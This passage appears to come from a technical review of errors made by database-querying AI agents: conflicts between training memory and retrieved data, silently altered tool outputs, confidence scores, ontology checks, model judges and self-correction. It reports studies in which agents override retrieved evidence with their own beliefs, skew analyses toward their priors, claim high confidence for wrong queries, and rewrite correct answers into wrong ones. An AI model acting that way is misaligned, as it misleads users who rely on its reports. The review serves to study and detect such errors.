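Singh counts the most replies as fabrication. In one of them, the agent said that no profile data was available for a user and offered to check another ID. In a reply counted as honest, the agent said it had been unable to retrieve a profile and that the data might not be available. The second reply is more careful, but neither contains an invented fact. To count as honest, a reply had to attribute the missing data to a technical failure, even though a successful call that returns an empty list gives the agent no evidence of one. Singh's 56.6% figure therefore mainly measures how often models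 take a faulty response at face value.

Studies also differ in how they treat vague caution. *MCAIR* (2026), which describes a method for detecting unfaithful agents, accepts an answer as honest if it clearly warns that the agent didn't use the required file. A phrase such as "based on available information" isn't enough. Li and colleagues count a denial even if the model hedged it.

The 8.1% and 12% figures are the most comparable, since both mainly concern values the tool did not return. Each study had fewer than 100 cases, so chance could easily explain the difference. One model also produced most of the invented figures on the live service.

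The live service had records of matching people, so its data contradicted the claim that "there are no such people". The tools in the other two studies had no database behind them, so no record could have contradicted a model when it told Singh's imaginary user that there was no profile.

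## When the model's memory and the data disagree

A model that queries a database also stores many facts from training, called its parametric memory. When this memory and the retrieved data differ, the agent can make an error by relying on either one.

Suppose a user asks who runs the payments company PayPal, and the source is up to date:

```
paypal  chiefExecutive  enriqueLores .
```

Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as CEO of PayPal on 1 March 2026. A model trained before then would have learned that Chriss was CEO. If the agent retrieves a triple that lists Lores as CEO and still replies "Alex Chriss", it has used outdated training data instead of the correct data it retrieved.

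Now suppose a graph has the wrong date for the Battle of White Mountain, which took place near Prague in 1620:

```
battleOfWhiteMountain  date  2013 .
```

An agent that replies "2013" has accepted wrong data that the model's memory could have corrected.

| Question | Agent follows the data | Agent follows memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs PayPal? | True | False, and both a grounded error and a fabrication |
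| When was the battle? | False, but not a grounded error, because the source is wrong | True, but a fabrication |

### Facts that changed after training

The PayPal question comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which tested web-searching models on 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as football transfers and drug labels. In August 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, whether Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

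The old article matched the model's memory, so memory may not be the only cause of the error. A graph that lists past office holders alongside current ones, as Wikidata does, could lead an agent to the same kind of error.

The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results for each question, always including a page with the right answer. Outdated answers were most common when the models relied on the short extracts in the list of results:

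| What the model read | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Extracts only | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) |
| A page that it opened but did not cite | 17 of 990 (1.7%) |
| A page that it opened and cited | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |

Some of this difference may come from the models themselves, since the weakest one also opened the fewest pages. A more direct test used about 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 when it had to find the right page, but none when the page was already in its prompt. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the number fell only from 16 to 8 of 49. An agent that queries a database usually receives the value itself, which is closer to having the page in the prompt.

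Walters and colleagues also examined the internal computations of three models. A language model computes each word in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word ranks highest after each layer. The prompt contained a footballer's current Wikipedia page, which named his new club. When Qwen3-8B wrongly answered with the old club, the new club had ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The page had therefore influenced the model before it gave the wrong answer.

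However, the prompt also contained a list of facts that named the old club. The new club conflicted with both that list and the model's memory, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

### Data the model does not believe

If models resist data they think is false, they should make more mistakes when they report it. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with triples about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. They prepared three versions:

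- Factual triples, such as the real date of a battle.
- Counterfactual triples, with names, places or dates swapped for others of the same type.
- Fictional triples, with invented names.

Nine open-weight models turned the triples into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored how faithfully each text reproduced its triples, on a scale from 1 to 5:

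| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual triples lowered the average score by only 0.049. If each extra mistake lowered a text's score by two points, that would be about one more mistake in every 40 texts. Language had a much larger effect, as the average score was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

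Even this small effect may come from the scoring. On 648 texts that the researchers also scored by hand, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points for factual triples and by 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point difference is larger than the effect. The drop was 0.177 when measured with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores agreed less well with the human ones. A study that relied on DeepSeek alone could have concluded that disbelief was a problem.

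To recognize false triples, the models also needed to have learned facts that contradicted them. When asked to classify each set of triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the small ones did little better than chance. Many false triples therefore contradicted nothing the models had learned. But the large models scored almost the same on triples they classified as factual (4.94) as on those they classified as counterfactual (4.92), so missing knowledge can't fully explain the result.

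Kochelka and colleagues then told the models to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct it or add disclaimers. The average score fell by 0.012, and 88% of texts kept the same score. Such an instruction can't help much if the models were already following the data.

In one exception, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 where the triple gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. In another, it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Both count as errors because the task was to reproduce the triples, but 1620 is the correct year and would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know the date of the battle.

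The effect may be small because turning a triple into a sentence requires little knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between memory and supplied text had little effect on performance in such tasks but considerably impaired it in tasks that draw heavily on knowledge. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have given them more opportunity to identify possible errors in the data.

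### Memory in the agent's earlier decisions

The model's memory can affect how an agent turns triples into sentences, and also how it decides what to look up and whether it has found enough. For example, some models wrote Wikidata identifiers recalled from training even when the prompt supplied different ones.

Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) found in *GRASP: Graph Agentic Search over Propositions* that the model's memory affected their system's answers. Their GRASP shares only its name with Walter and Bast's SPARQL agent. It answers questions from text. It first extracts short statements, called propositions, and links them to the people, places and things they mention. It then splits a question into steps and assigns each step to a separate agent.

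The researchers traced 50 wrong answers on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts:

| Source of the error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| An agent had enough evidence but drew the wrong conclusion | 23 |
| The plan was wrong | 13 |
| The search missed a fact or followed the wrong entity | 8 |
| The benchmark confused two entities with the same name | 6 |

One recurring cause among the 23 was "parametric leakage", in which the agent overrode the retrieved evidence with what the model remembered. The others were choosing the most prominent candidate, answering at the wrong level of detail and misreading the question. Jenkins and colleagues do not report a count for each cause, so the number due to leakage is unknown.

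Leakage can also raise a system's score. Without any retrieved text, Gemini 3 Flash answered 39.5% of questions exactly right on HotpotQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia. GRASP reached 63.1% with the same model. Some of GRASP's correct answers may therefore have come from the model's memory, but the score doesn't show how many. On a third benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, adding text from a single search lowered the model's score from 39.6% to 36.1%. The retrieved text apparently led the model to miss some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

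Beliefs from training can also affect how an agent analyses data. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical numbers under different labels. In one task, the agents had to decide from 20,000 invented health records whether an exposure, labelled "COVID-19 vaccination", "alcohol" or "exposure X", caused throat cancer.

The records contained a real harmful effect, but an agent could hide it by adjusting for doctor's visits after the exposure. Across 1,800 runs on medicine, elections and geopolitics, agents answered yes most often when the label matched their prior beliefs and least often when it contradicted them. Some also chose different calculations depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task.

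Such an answer would be hard to catch because it is based on a valid calculation over real rows. Yang notes that prior knowledge can legitimately inform a conclusion, but a user who asks what the records show may not want the model's general beliefs about vaccines mixed in. More specific instructions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Wrong or missing data that memory could have corrected

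To study the opposite mistake, researchers need to know what the model would have said without the data. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a benchmark called GRACE for this purpose. They asked each question without any data, and then with four versions of the relevant part of Wikidata:

| Version | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| Clean | The right answer |
| Broken | No answer, because one necessary triple is missing |
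| Wrong branch | A wrong answer in place of the right one |
| Competing | Both the right answer and a wrong one |

When the graph contained a wrong answer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got only 8.2% of the questions it could answer from memory right, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the researchers had the model write notes from memory first and then gave it those notes together with the graph, it got 67.0% right.

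*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same mistake in agents with tools. In one case, the model recalled the correct identifier, but a web search returned a different one, which the agent used in its calculation. In other cases, the search found nothing and the agent gave no answer, although the model might have answered correctly without tools.

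Sometimes the agent needs ordinary knowledge that nobody would think to put in a graph. Klein and Ohnemus (2025), in *ARK-V1*, asked their agent whether the city where Francesco Renzi was born has a name that is also a common human name. The city was Florence, but most of the models they tested failed because the graph did not record it as a personal name.

### When the tool returns a wrong value

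A tool can also return wrong data from a correct source. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, simulated this with a program that altered the output of an agent's tools and left the underlying tables alone. In one example, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue:

| | Store | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | B | $450,000 |
| Altered output | A | $450,000 |

The call returns a success status and a plausible amount. The model's memory can't help because the stores are invented, but the agent can still check the original rows. If the agent names Store A, it makes a grounded error.

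On 118 tasks with a GPT model, the altered output lowered success in all three of the frameworks tested:

| Framework | Correct output | Altered output | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

The agent never received an altered value in 14% to 26% of the runs meant to include one, so the drop is probably larger in the runs where it did.

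A second attempt helped if the fault occurred only once. With Claude Haiku 4.5, success rose from 89% to 100% when the agent started again and gave its second answer, but only to 90% when the second attempt began with the first answer and an instruction to verify it. The first answer may have influenced the check.

Starting again worked because the program altered only the first relevant output. In another experiment, Tao and Yin let the fault recur. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked its result and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these runs, every relevant check also returned altered data. In each of the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the scoring program could identify the correct answer in the output of only one run. The agents may therefore have rarely seen a clear correction in these 101 runs.

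A smaller test, on 24 tasks with public data, gave a similar result. Agents reviewing an earlier wrong result corrected it in 47 of 48 attempts when they received correct data, and in none when every relevant value was altered. Repeating a call to a faulty tool is therefore a poor check, however carefully the agent reads the result. The main tests used planted errors and tables of at most 12 rows, so they don't show how common such faults are in practice.

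### Should an agent always trust its source?

The simplest policy is to follow the source whenever it has an answer. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives the example of a model that remembers Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister but retrieves a news report that names Keir Starmer. Defaulting to memory would defeat the purpose of retrieving the report.

The argument is even stronger for private data, where any figure from the model that conflicts with the database is a guess. The policy also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a user who notices a wrong value can trace it to a record and correct it.

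Models may also be poor judges of when to make an exception. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer questions once from memory and once with tools, and then choose between the answers if they differed. From their figures one can calculate how many mistakes each policy would make per 100 questions, counting only cases in which exactly one answer was right:

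| Model | Model chooses | Always the tool | Always memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.2 | 11.6 | 8.3 |

For the first three models, always trusting the tool would have been better than letting the model choose. Qwen made more mistakes with tools than from memory, so always trusting the tool would have been the worst of the three policies for it. The models are old and the questions came mostly from mathematics and exams, so the numbers may not carry over to databases. Still, they show that the best policy depends on how reliable the tool is.

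Pham and Tran turn this into a general argument against fixed policies. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. Let π be the share of cases in which the data is right. If S(1) is a policy's average score with right data and S(0) its average score with wrong data, then overall it scores:

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

On GRACE, methods that followed the graph scored roughly 70 when the data were correct and −65 when they were wrong, on a scale from −100 to 100. Such a method would score about 69 if 99% of the data were correct, but only 2.5 if half were. An agent that knew what share of each source's data was correct could choose the best policy for that source, so it would do at least as well on every source as any single policy.

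The same reasoning applies to a single disagreement. Let s be the probability that the source is right and m the probability that memory is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, then:

P(source is right) = s(1 − m) / (s(1 − m) + m(1 − s))

With a source that is right 99% of the time, the result depends heavily on how well the model knows the fact:

| What the model remembers | m | P(source is right) |
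|---|---|---|
| Something that may well have changed | 50% | 99% |
| Something it usually gets right | 90% | 92% |
| A famous date | 99.9% | 9% |

The values of m are only illustrative, but they show that an agent should trust its memory over the source only when its memory is more reliable, as it probably is for the Battle of White Mountain. If the source has no information on the question, as the graph had none on the name Florence, the comparison doesn't apply, and the agent has to consider how complete the source is.

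The size of the disagreement does not show which side is right. One method that Pham and Tran tested, AdaCAD, gives retrieved data more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a wrong graph, the average weight was almost the same whether the model knew the answer (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions where it knew the answer, the model was wrong 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

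Their own system estimates how reliable each remembered fact is, factors in the user's estimate of π, and gives no answer when its confidence is too low. When a quarter of the graphs were correct, it scored 45.3 with Qwen, while the best alternative scored 29.4. This advantage disappears as the share of correct data approaches 100%, when following the source is the best policy.

The system also depends on the model's knowledge. The model got 60% of yes-or-no questions about housing law wrong when answering from memory. On these questions, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for just reading the supplied text. On another outside benchmark, the system's confidence with Llama averaged 49%, but only 18% of its answers were right.

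Following the source is the better default for a company's own well-maintained database. Weighing the data against the model's memory makes more sense for well-known facts in a source with many errors, if someone can estimate how many.

Neither policy accounts for disagreements caused by the query. For example, an agent asked for the highest mountain in the country of Georgia may look up the U.S. state and retrieve Brasstown Bald, while the model's memory gives Shkhara. The source has the right mountain for each Georgia, so the agent should check that it queried the right entity before choosing between the answers.

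## Detecting the errors through confidence and checks

Suppose a user asks how many of an organisation's sites in Texas hold toluene, a solvent. The agent runs this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sites
WHERE chemical = 'toluene' AND location = 'Texas';
```

The result is 2, but the correct number is 213. The organisation stopped filling in the `location` column years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier, as in `TX-0418`. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes this case, with different names, as typical in practice.

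The agent sounds certain because nothing in the query or its result indicates an error. The table and column exist, the query runs successfully, and two rows match.

A successful run is very weak evidence that a query is right. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 questions from BIRD, and 45% of them were correct. Whether a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *ErrorLLM* that only 3% of the wrong queries in their pilot test raised an error, so error messages gave no warning about the other 97%.

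### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest approach is to have the model state its confidence. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) warns that these statements are often poorly calibrated. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. The model stated at least 90% confidence for almost every query, but only 47% of the revised queries were right.

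A program can also read the probability the model assigned to each word of the query, or sample several queries for the same question and measure how much they agree. Richardson compared these signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
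| How many of eight samples give the same result | 0.61 |
| The model's own word probabilities | 0.67 |
| How many of eight samples are identical as text | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge of its own queries | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.78 |
| Both judges combined | 0.82 |

Only the judges scored above 0.68, including GPT-4o-mini when it judged its own queries. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven methods, and sampling was the strongest of those that don't need access to the model's internals.

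### Sampling the same question several times

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. For SQL, a program can treat two queries as having the same meaning if they return the same result. It groups K samples by result, calculates the share p of the samples in each group, and computes:

H = −Σ p log p

score = 1 − H / log K

Take the user who wants the highest point in Georgia, the country. With five samples, the score could be:

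| Results of five samples | Score |
|---|---|
| Five different mountains, because the model made up a new identifier each time | 0 |
| Brasstown Bald four times, Shkhara once | 0.69 |
| Brasstown Bald five times, because the model always took Georgia to be the US state | 1 |

Sampling a model several times can expose fabricated answers that change between attempts, but not errors where the model misreads the retrieved data the same way every time. These grounded errors receive the highest confidence scores.

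The score also doesn't depend on which of the five answers the user sees. In the second row it is 0.69 whether the agent shows Brasstown Bald or Shkhara. Venkat and Anjali therefore prefer the share of samples that agree with the answer shown, which would be 80% or 20%. In their tests, however, the choice of measure changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

They took five samples from GPT-5.1 for each question in the development sets of Spider and BIRD. Their published counts give the accuracy at each level of agreement:

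| Samples that agree, including the one shown | Correct on Spider | Correct on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 849 of 889 (96%) | 970 of 1,077 (90%) |
| 3 | 27 of 34 (79%) | 95 of 130 (73%) |
| 2 or fewer | 34 of 60 (57%) | 110 of 217 (51%) |

Agreement among samples is clearly informative, but 40 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider and 107 of the 249 on BIRD had the support of at least four samples. So about half of the errors were stable enough to look like confident, correct answers. The exact counts are uncertain because another model, GPT-5.4, judged which answers were right.

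Richardson found a similar pattern. Agreement among the model's attempts detected errors well on questions that needed a nested query, with an AUROC of 0.80, because the attempts visibly differed. It did worse on simple queries, where the model was often "confidently and unanimously wrong".

These tests give less support to the other half of the argument, that sampling catches inventions, because the models rarely invented a table or column. Sampling can also miss an invention that the model repeats. For example, a model that remembers the wrong chief executive may name the same person five times. Yang and Al Mamun (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, point out that repeated samples tend to be identical to the first answer, which makes sampling a weaker check on ordinary text as well.

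A second model may not make the same errors as the first. When Venkat and Anjali also gave each Spider question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its result differed from GPT-5.1's in 28% of cases. GPT-5.1 was right in 81% of those, compared with 93% overall. Using the disagreement to break ties between answers with equal support raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. But two models would probably both search the `location` column for Texas, since nothing in the schema indicates that the column is out of date.

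### Declining to answer

A system can use a confidence score to decide when to withhold an answer. If Venkat and Anjali's system had withheld every Spider answer that only one or two samples supported, it would have withheld 36% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones.

When a model is often wrong, it has to leave more questions unanswered to keep its error rate low. Richardson looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 30%. With all the signals combined, including the judges, the system could answer 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. With agreement alone, no threshold met the target.

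Some methods offer a statistical guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* tested one that works as follows:

1. The model writes 50 queries for each question, and a program groups them by result.
2. The share of queries in the largest group serves as the confidence score.
3. On half of the questions, the program chooses a threshold so that the system is expected to give a wrong answer to at most 10% of all questions.
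4. On the other half, the system answers only if the score reaches the threshold.

Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two models without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. By their judgement, the systems answered 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions wrongly. The fault lies in the benchmark from which the program learned its threshold, not in the mathematics. The benchmark accepts any query whose result matches on one database, and a wrong query can match by luck. A company would have the same problem if it set a threshold using past answers that nobody had checked carefully.

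All of these studies concern SQL. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* describes a SPARQL system that answers "unknown", regardless of the model's confidence, if its query still conflicts with the ontology after three repair attempts. This happened for 8% of questions.

### Checking a query against an ontology

SAGA uses declared domains to filter properties before the model writes a query. A program can also check the finished query against an ontology. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, show with an invented graph about Dublin how a check on the finished query can succeed or fail. The ontology contains:

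```
birthDate     domain: Person
birthPlace    domain: Person    range: Place
Person and City have no members in common
```

The graph lists Dublin as a city and gives its population, but the ontology doesn't declare the `population` property. Three questions then produce three different outcomes:

| Question | Condition in the agent's query | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | `dublin birthDate ?d` | Flag | Error caught, because a city can't have a birth date |
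| What is the population of Dublin? | `dublin population ?p` | Flag | False alarm: the query is right, but the property is undeclared |
| Who founded Dublin? | `?p birthPlace dublin` | Pass | Error missed: the query finds people born in Dublin |

The first query would have returned nothing anyway, so the check adds little. The third returns a list of real people, and all the types fit.

In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda combine such checks with repair. In one of their examples, an insurance database links claims to a "policy coverage detail", which belongs to a policy. GPT-4 tended to link claims directly to policies, as most people would expect. The program finds the conflict with the declared range, describes it in a sentence, and sends that description back to the model so it can rewrite the query.

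With up to three repairs, the system got 72.55% of the answers right and 19.44% wrong. Allemang and Sequeda compare this with 42.88% before repair, but that figure counts correct queries as failures if the check wrongly flagged them at the first attempt. Their earlier study, which used the same prompt without the check, gives a fairer baseline of 54.2%, so the gain is about 18 points.

Some of that gain may have little to do with false statements, because about 30% of the rule violations concerned output that showed identifiers instead of readable names. Allemang and Sequeda also don't report how often the check flagged a correct query. Both worked at data.world, which uses the method in a commercial product.

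### Planted faults and real mistakes

Orzechowski and colleagues measured false alarms directly. Using UniProt, a public knowledge graph about proteins, they put 210 questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models, asking each model every question three times. This produced 4,410 answers, of which 3,383 contained a query that a program could check. About 15.5% of those 3,383 answers were wrong.

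The researchers also planted faults in correct queries, for instance by replacing a property with one meant for a different type of thing. This gave them 9,753 faulty queries whose answers had changed, and 3,630 correct queries for measuring false alarms.

One study compared three kinds of ontology. UniProt's experts wrote the curated one. A program derived another from patterns that occur at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a summary of the data, sometimes with the names masked so that it could not recall the published ontology. In the baseline, the agent tried again whenever a query returned no rows.

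| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on an empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Ontologies written by a model, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |

The first two columns concern the agents' real answers. Retrying on an empty result was the best of these checks on planted faults but the worst on real errors. Most planted faults made the query return nothing, while almost all of the agents' real mistakes returned plausible rows, because agents have usually dealt with empty results before they answer.

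Venkat and Anjali found the same gap with SQL. Their company's original scoring system withheld every answer with a planted bad join or nonexistent table, but only 44% of the wrong answers the model itself produced. It also withheld 36% of the correct answers. Tests with planted faults can therefore greatly overstate how well a check catches real errors.

The curated ontology caught more real errors than the two alternatives in the table, but it flagged correct answers at almost as high a rate as wrong ones. The published rates imply that it flagged roughly 580 answers, of which about 480 were correct. Its flags were right 17.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for flagging answers at random. The difference is well within the margin of error.

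Leaving names unmasked in the prompt made a model's ontology less predictable. Of the three ontologies Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this way, two performed much like the one derived from the data. The third caught 43.4% of wrong answers but also flagged 24.3% of correct ones.

These rates apply to agents that answered most questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 96% of the generated questions correctly, but only 12% of 170 separate questions that people wrote about UniProt. On those 170 questions, its curated check was 8.7 points better than random flagging.

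Orzechowski and colleagues also ran the rules from Allemang and Sequeda's paper on the UniProt answers. All eight rules flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct ones. Without the two rules about identifiers in the output, the remaining six flagged 35% of the wrong answers and 22% of the correct ones. The rules can therefore help somewhat to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but the full set as published would send back nearly every query.

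### Why the ontology was wrong so often

A curated ontology describes how experts intended the data to look, but the data may not match. UniProt's ontology declares that one property holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a graph of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that the data use at least 15,000 times each. Any correct query that uses one of those properties sets off a false alarm, like the one for Dublin's population.

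Two annotators examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs and agreed on the cause of 28. Of these, 17 came from an undeclared term and 11 from reading the ontology as a complete set of rules, for example by treating a missing type as a violation.

The ontology derived from the data avoids most of these problems because it can't forbid a pattern that is common in the data. It also had some advantage in the comparison on planted faults, because the researchers had used its patterns to create many of those faults. It still missed more than 90% of the errors in real answers.

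The type of fault largely explains the misses:

| Planted fault | Returned no rows | Caught by the curated ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Class, property or constant of the wrong type | 80.0% | 55.3% |
| Constant of the right type, but the wrong one | 46.8% | 3.1% |
| Changed meaning, e.g. the minimum instead of the maximum | 41.2% | 0% |

The wrong Georgia would belong in the third row if the user meant a different US state, and the Argentine films involve no conflict of types. The annotators also coded 64 real errors that every check had missed, and they agreed on 41. Of these, 21 queries took a wrong path through the graph and 13 had a wrong filter or scope. Even an ontology without mistakes would have missed almost all of them.

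In an exploratory comparison, a check based on a curated ontology caught fewer errors when the model had already seen that ontology in its prompt, perhaps because the model had avoided the mistakes that the ontology can reveal. The check's detailed message also did no measurably better than a request to "re-check your answer".

### A language model as judge

Unlike an ontology check, a language model can compare the query with the question. In Orzechowski and colleagues' tests, each agent's own model judged its answers after reading the question, the query, the results and the reply. This check caught 40.3% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of the correct ones. That is twice the curated ontology's catch rate, with about the same rate of false alarms.

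When planted faults came with a written question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught about 98% of them, including all 41 changes of meaning that they judged. Judges, too, detect planted faults much more easily than real ones. A model is likely to judge its own mistakes as reasonable.

Using a judge from a different company may help. In Richardson's experiment, the scores from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated only moderately (0.43), and combining them worked better than using either judge alone. Judges were most useful on simple queries, where sampling was weakest. On these queries, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for agreement between samples.

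Richardson trained smaller models as judges, and they scored up to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones. A company could therefore train a cheap judge for its own database if it has enough past queries with known answers.

A judge can't detect a mistake that depends on facts it doesn't have. Venkat and Anjali describe an agent that answered a question about water use from tables of stored products. The organisation's definition of use covers what the stores issue, so the agent should have queried the stores' issue records. A judge without that definition could easily approve the query.

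### Corrections that spoil correct answers

A flag is useful only if the system does something sensible with it. Asking the agent to try again can fix a wrong answer, but it can also lead the agent to change a correct one. Hong and colleagues express the overall effect on accuracy as:

gain = (wrong answers flagged × share fixed − correct answers flagged × share spoiled) / all answers

The table applies this to four methods. Some of the counts come from the papers, and the rest follow from the published rates:

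| Method | Wrong answers flagged | Fixed | Correct answers flagged | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology on UniProt | 99 | 28 | 480 | 5 | +23 |
| Model as judge on UniProt | 211 | 40 | 463 | 83 | −43 |
| Self-correction on BIRD | 205 | 162 | 126 | 126 | +36 |
| ErrorLLM on BIRD | 516 | 278 | 128 | 119 | +159 |

The judge gave better warnings than the ontology, but acting on them made the agents less accurate. Agents almost always kept a correct answer after the ontology flagged it, but changed 18% of correct answers to wrong ones after the judge flagged them. This may be because an agent can check a flag about a property against the data, while the judge's argument about what the question means is harder to dismiss.

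Let q be the share of flags that fall on wrong answers, f the share of those answers that a retry fixes, and c the share of wrongly flagged answers that it spoils. Retrying then helps only if:

q > c / (f + c)

That threshold is about 3.5% for the ontology, whose flags were right 17% of the time, and about 49% for the judge, whose flags were right only 31% of the time. The judge could still have been useful for adding warnings to answers or sending answers to a person, because neither action changes a correct answer.

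In the table's self-correction method, GPT-4o reviews and rewrites its own queries. By these figures, it made every correct query it flagged incorrect. That may partly reflect how the researchers counted, since the method has no separate detection step and a query may count as flagged only if its result changed. But Hong and colleagues also observe that a model told to correct a query tends to change it even if it was right.

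This matters more when the original system is good, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that could be made wrong. OpenSearch-SQL's accuracy on BIRD fell from 71.38% to 61.28% after self-correction.

ErrorLLM separates detection from repair. Fixed rules first check for visible faults, such as the value "Complete" in a column that contains only "Completed". The rules raised no false alarms on BIRD but found just 6.5% of the wrong queries. In practice, however, they could flag a correct query about a company that is absent from the database.

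A small model then checks the query for 12 types of error. Hong and colleagues trained it on queries with deliberately added faults and on real mistakes. GPT-4o locates the faulty part and rewrites the query only if the small model finds an error.

ErrorLLM found 76% of the wrong queries, and about 80% of the queries it flagged were wrong. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD from 55.87% to 66.23%, but OpenSearch-SQL's only from 71.38% to 72.29%, a net gain of about 14 questions. It also broke most of the correct queries it flagged, so its advantage over self-correction came from finding more errors, not from repairs that did less harm. Many of BIRD's gold queries are faulty, so some of the queries it learned to correct may not have been wrong.

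### Rewriting the question

Metamorphic testing lets software testers find faults without knowing the right answer. *MT-Teql* (2020), which applied it to text-to-SQL, gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Since sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a tester can run the program on x and π − x, and if the results differ, the program has a fault.

For an agent, a tester can change the question or the database in a way that has a predictable effect. Take the shop that sent one order in two parcels, so that a faulty join gives a total of 250 instead of 150. Three possible tests are:

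| Change | What should happen | What the faulty query does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the "combined value" instead of the "total value" | Same result | Returns 250 both times, so it passes |
| Ask separately about orders of at least 100 and orders below 100 | The two results add up to the total | Returns 200 and 50, which add up to 250, so it passes |
| Split the second order's parcel in two | Same result | Rises from 250 to 300, so the test exposes it |

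The first two tests miss the error because the same faulty join affects both sides of the comparison. They would be more useful for a model whose interpretation depends on the exact wording. The third test works because it changes the data that the faulty join counts twice. But someone has to think of that test, and it requires a copy of the database that the tester can safely alter.

SQLHD, a 2025 system by Bo Yang and colleagues, applies metamorphic tests to text-to-SQL in two stages. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, it detected errors with an F1 of 69% to 83% on Spider and BIRD. They also cite a benchmark of semantic errors in SQL on which the best language models classified queries correctly 75% of the time. These figures don't show how SQLHD would compare with a language model judging the same queries, or how many correct answers a system would spoil by acting on SQLHD's warnings.

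### What a user can check in the query

As Rumiantsau and Fokeev note, users who don't see the SQL tend to trust the result. Showing them the query, or a plain list of its conditions, helps, but some errors leave no trace there:

| Error | Can the user see it in the query? |
|---|---|
| The agent left out the condition that results must be films | Yes |
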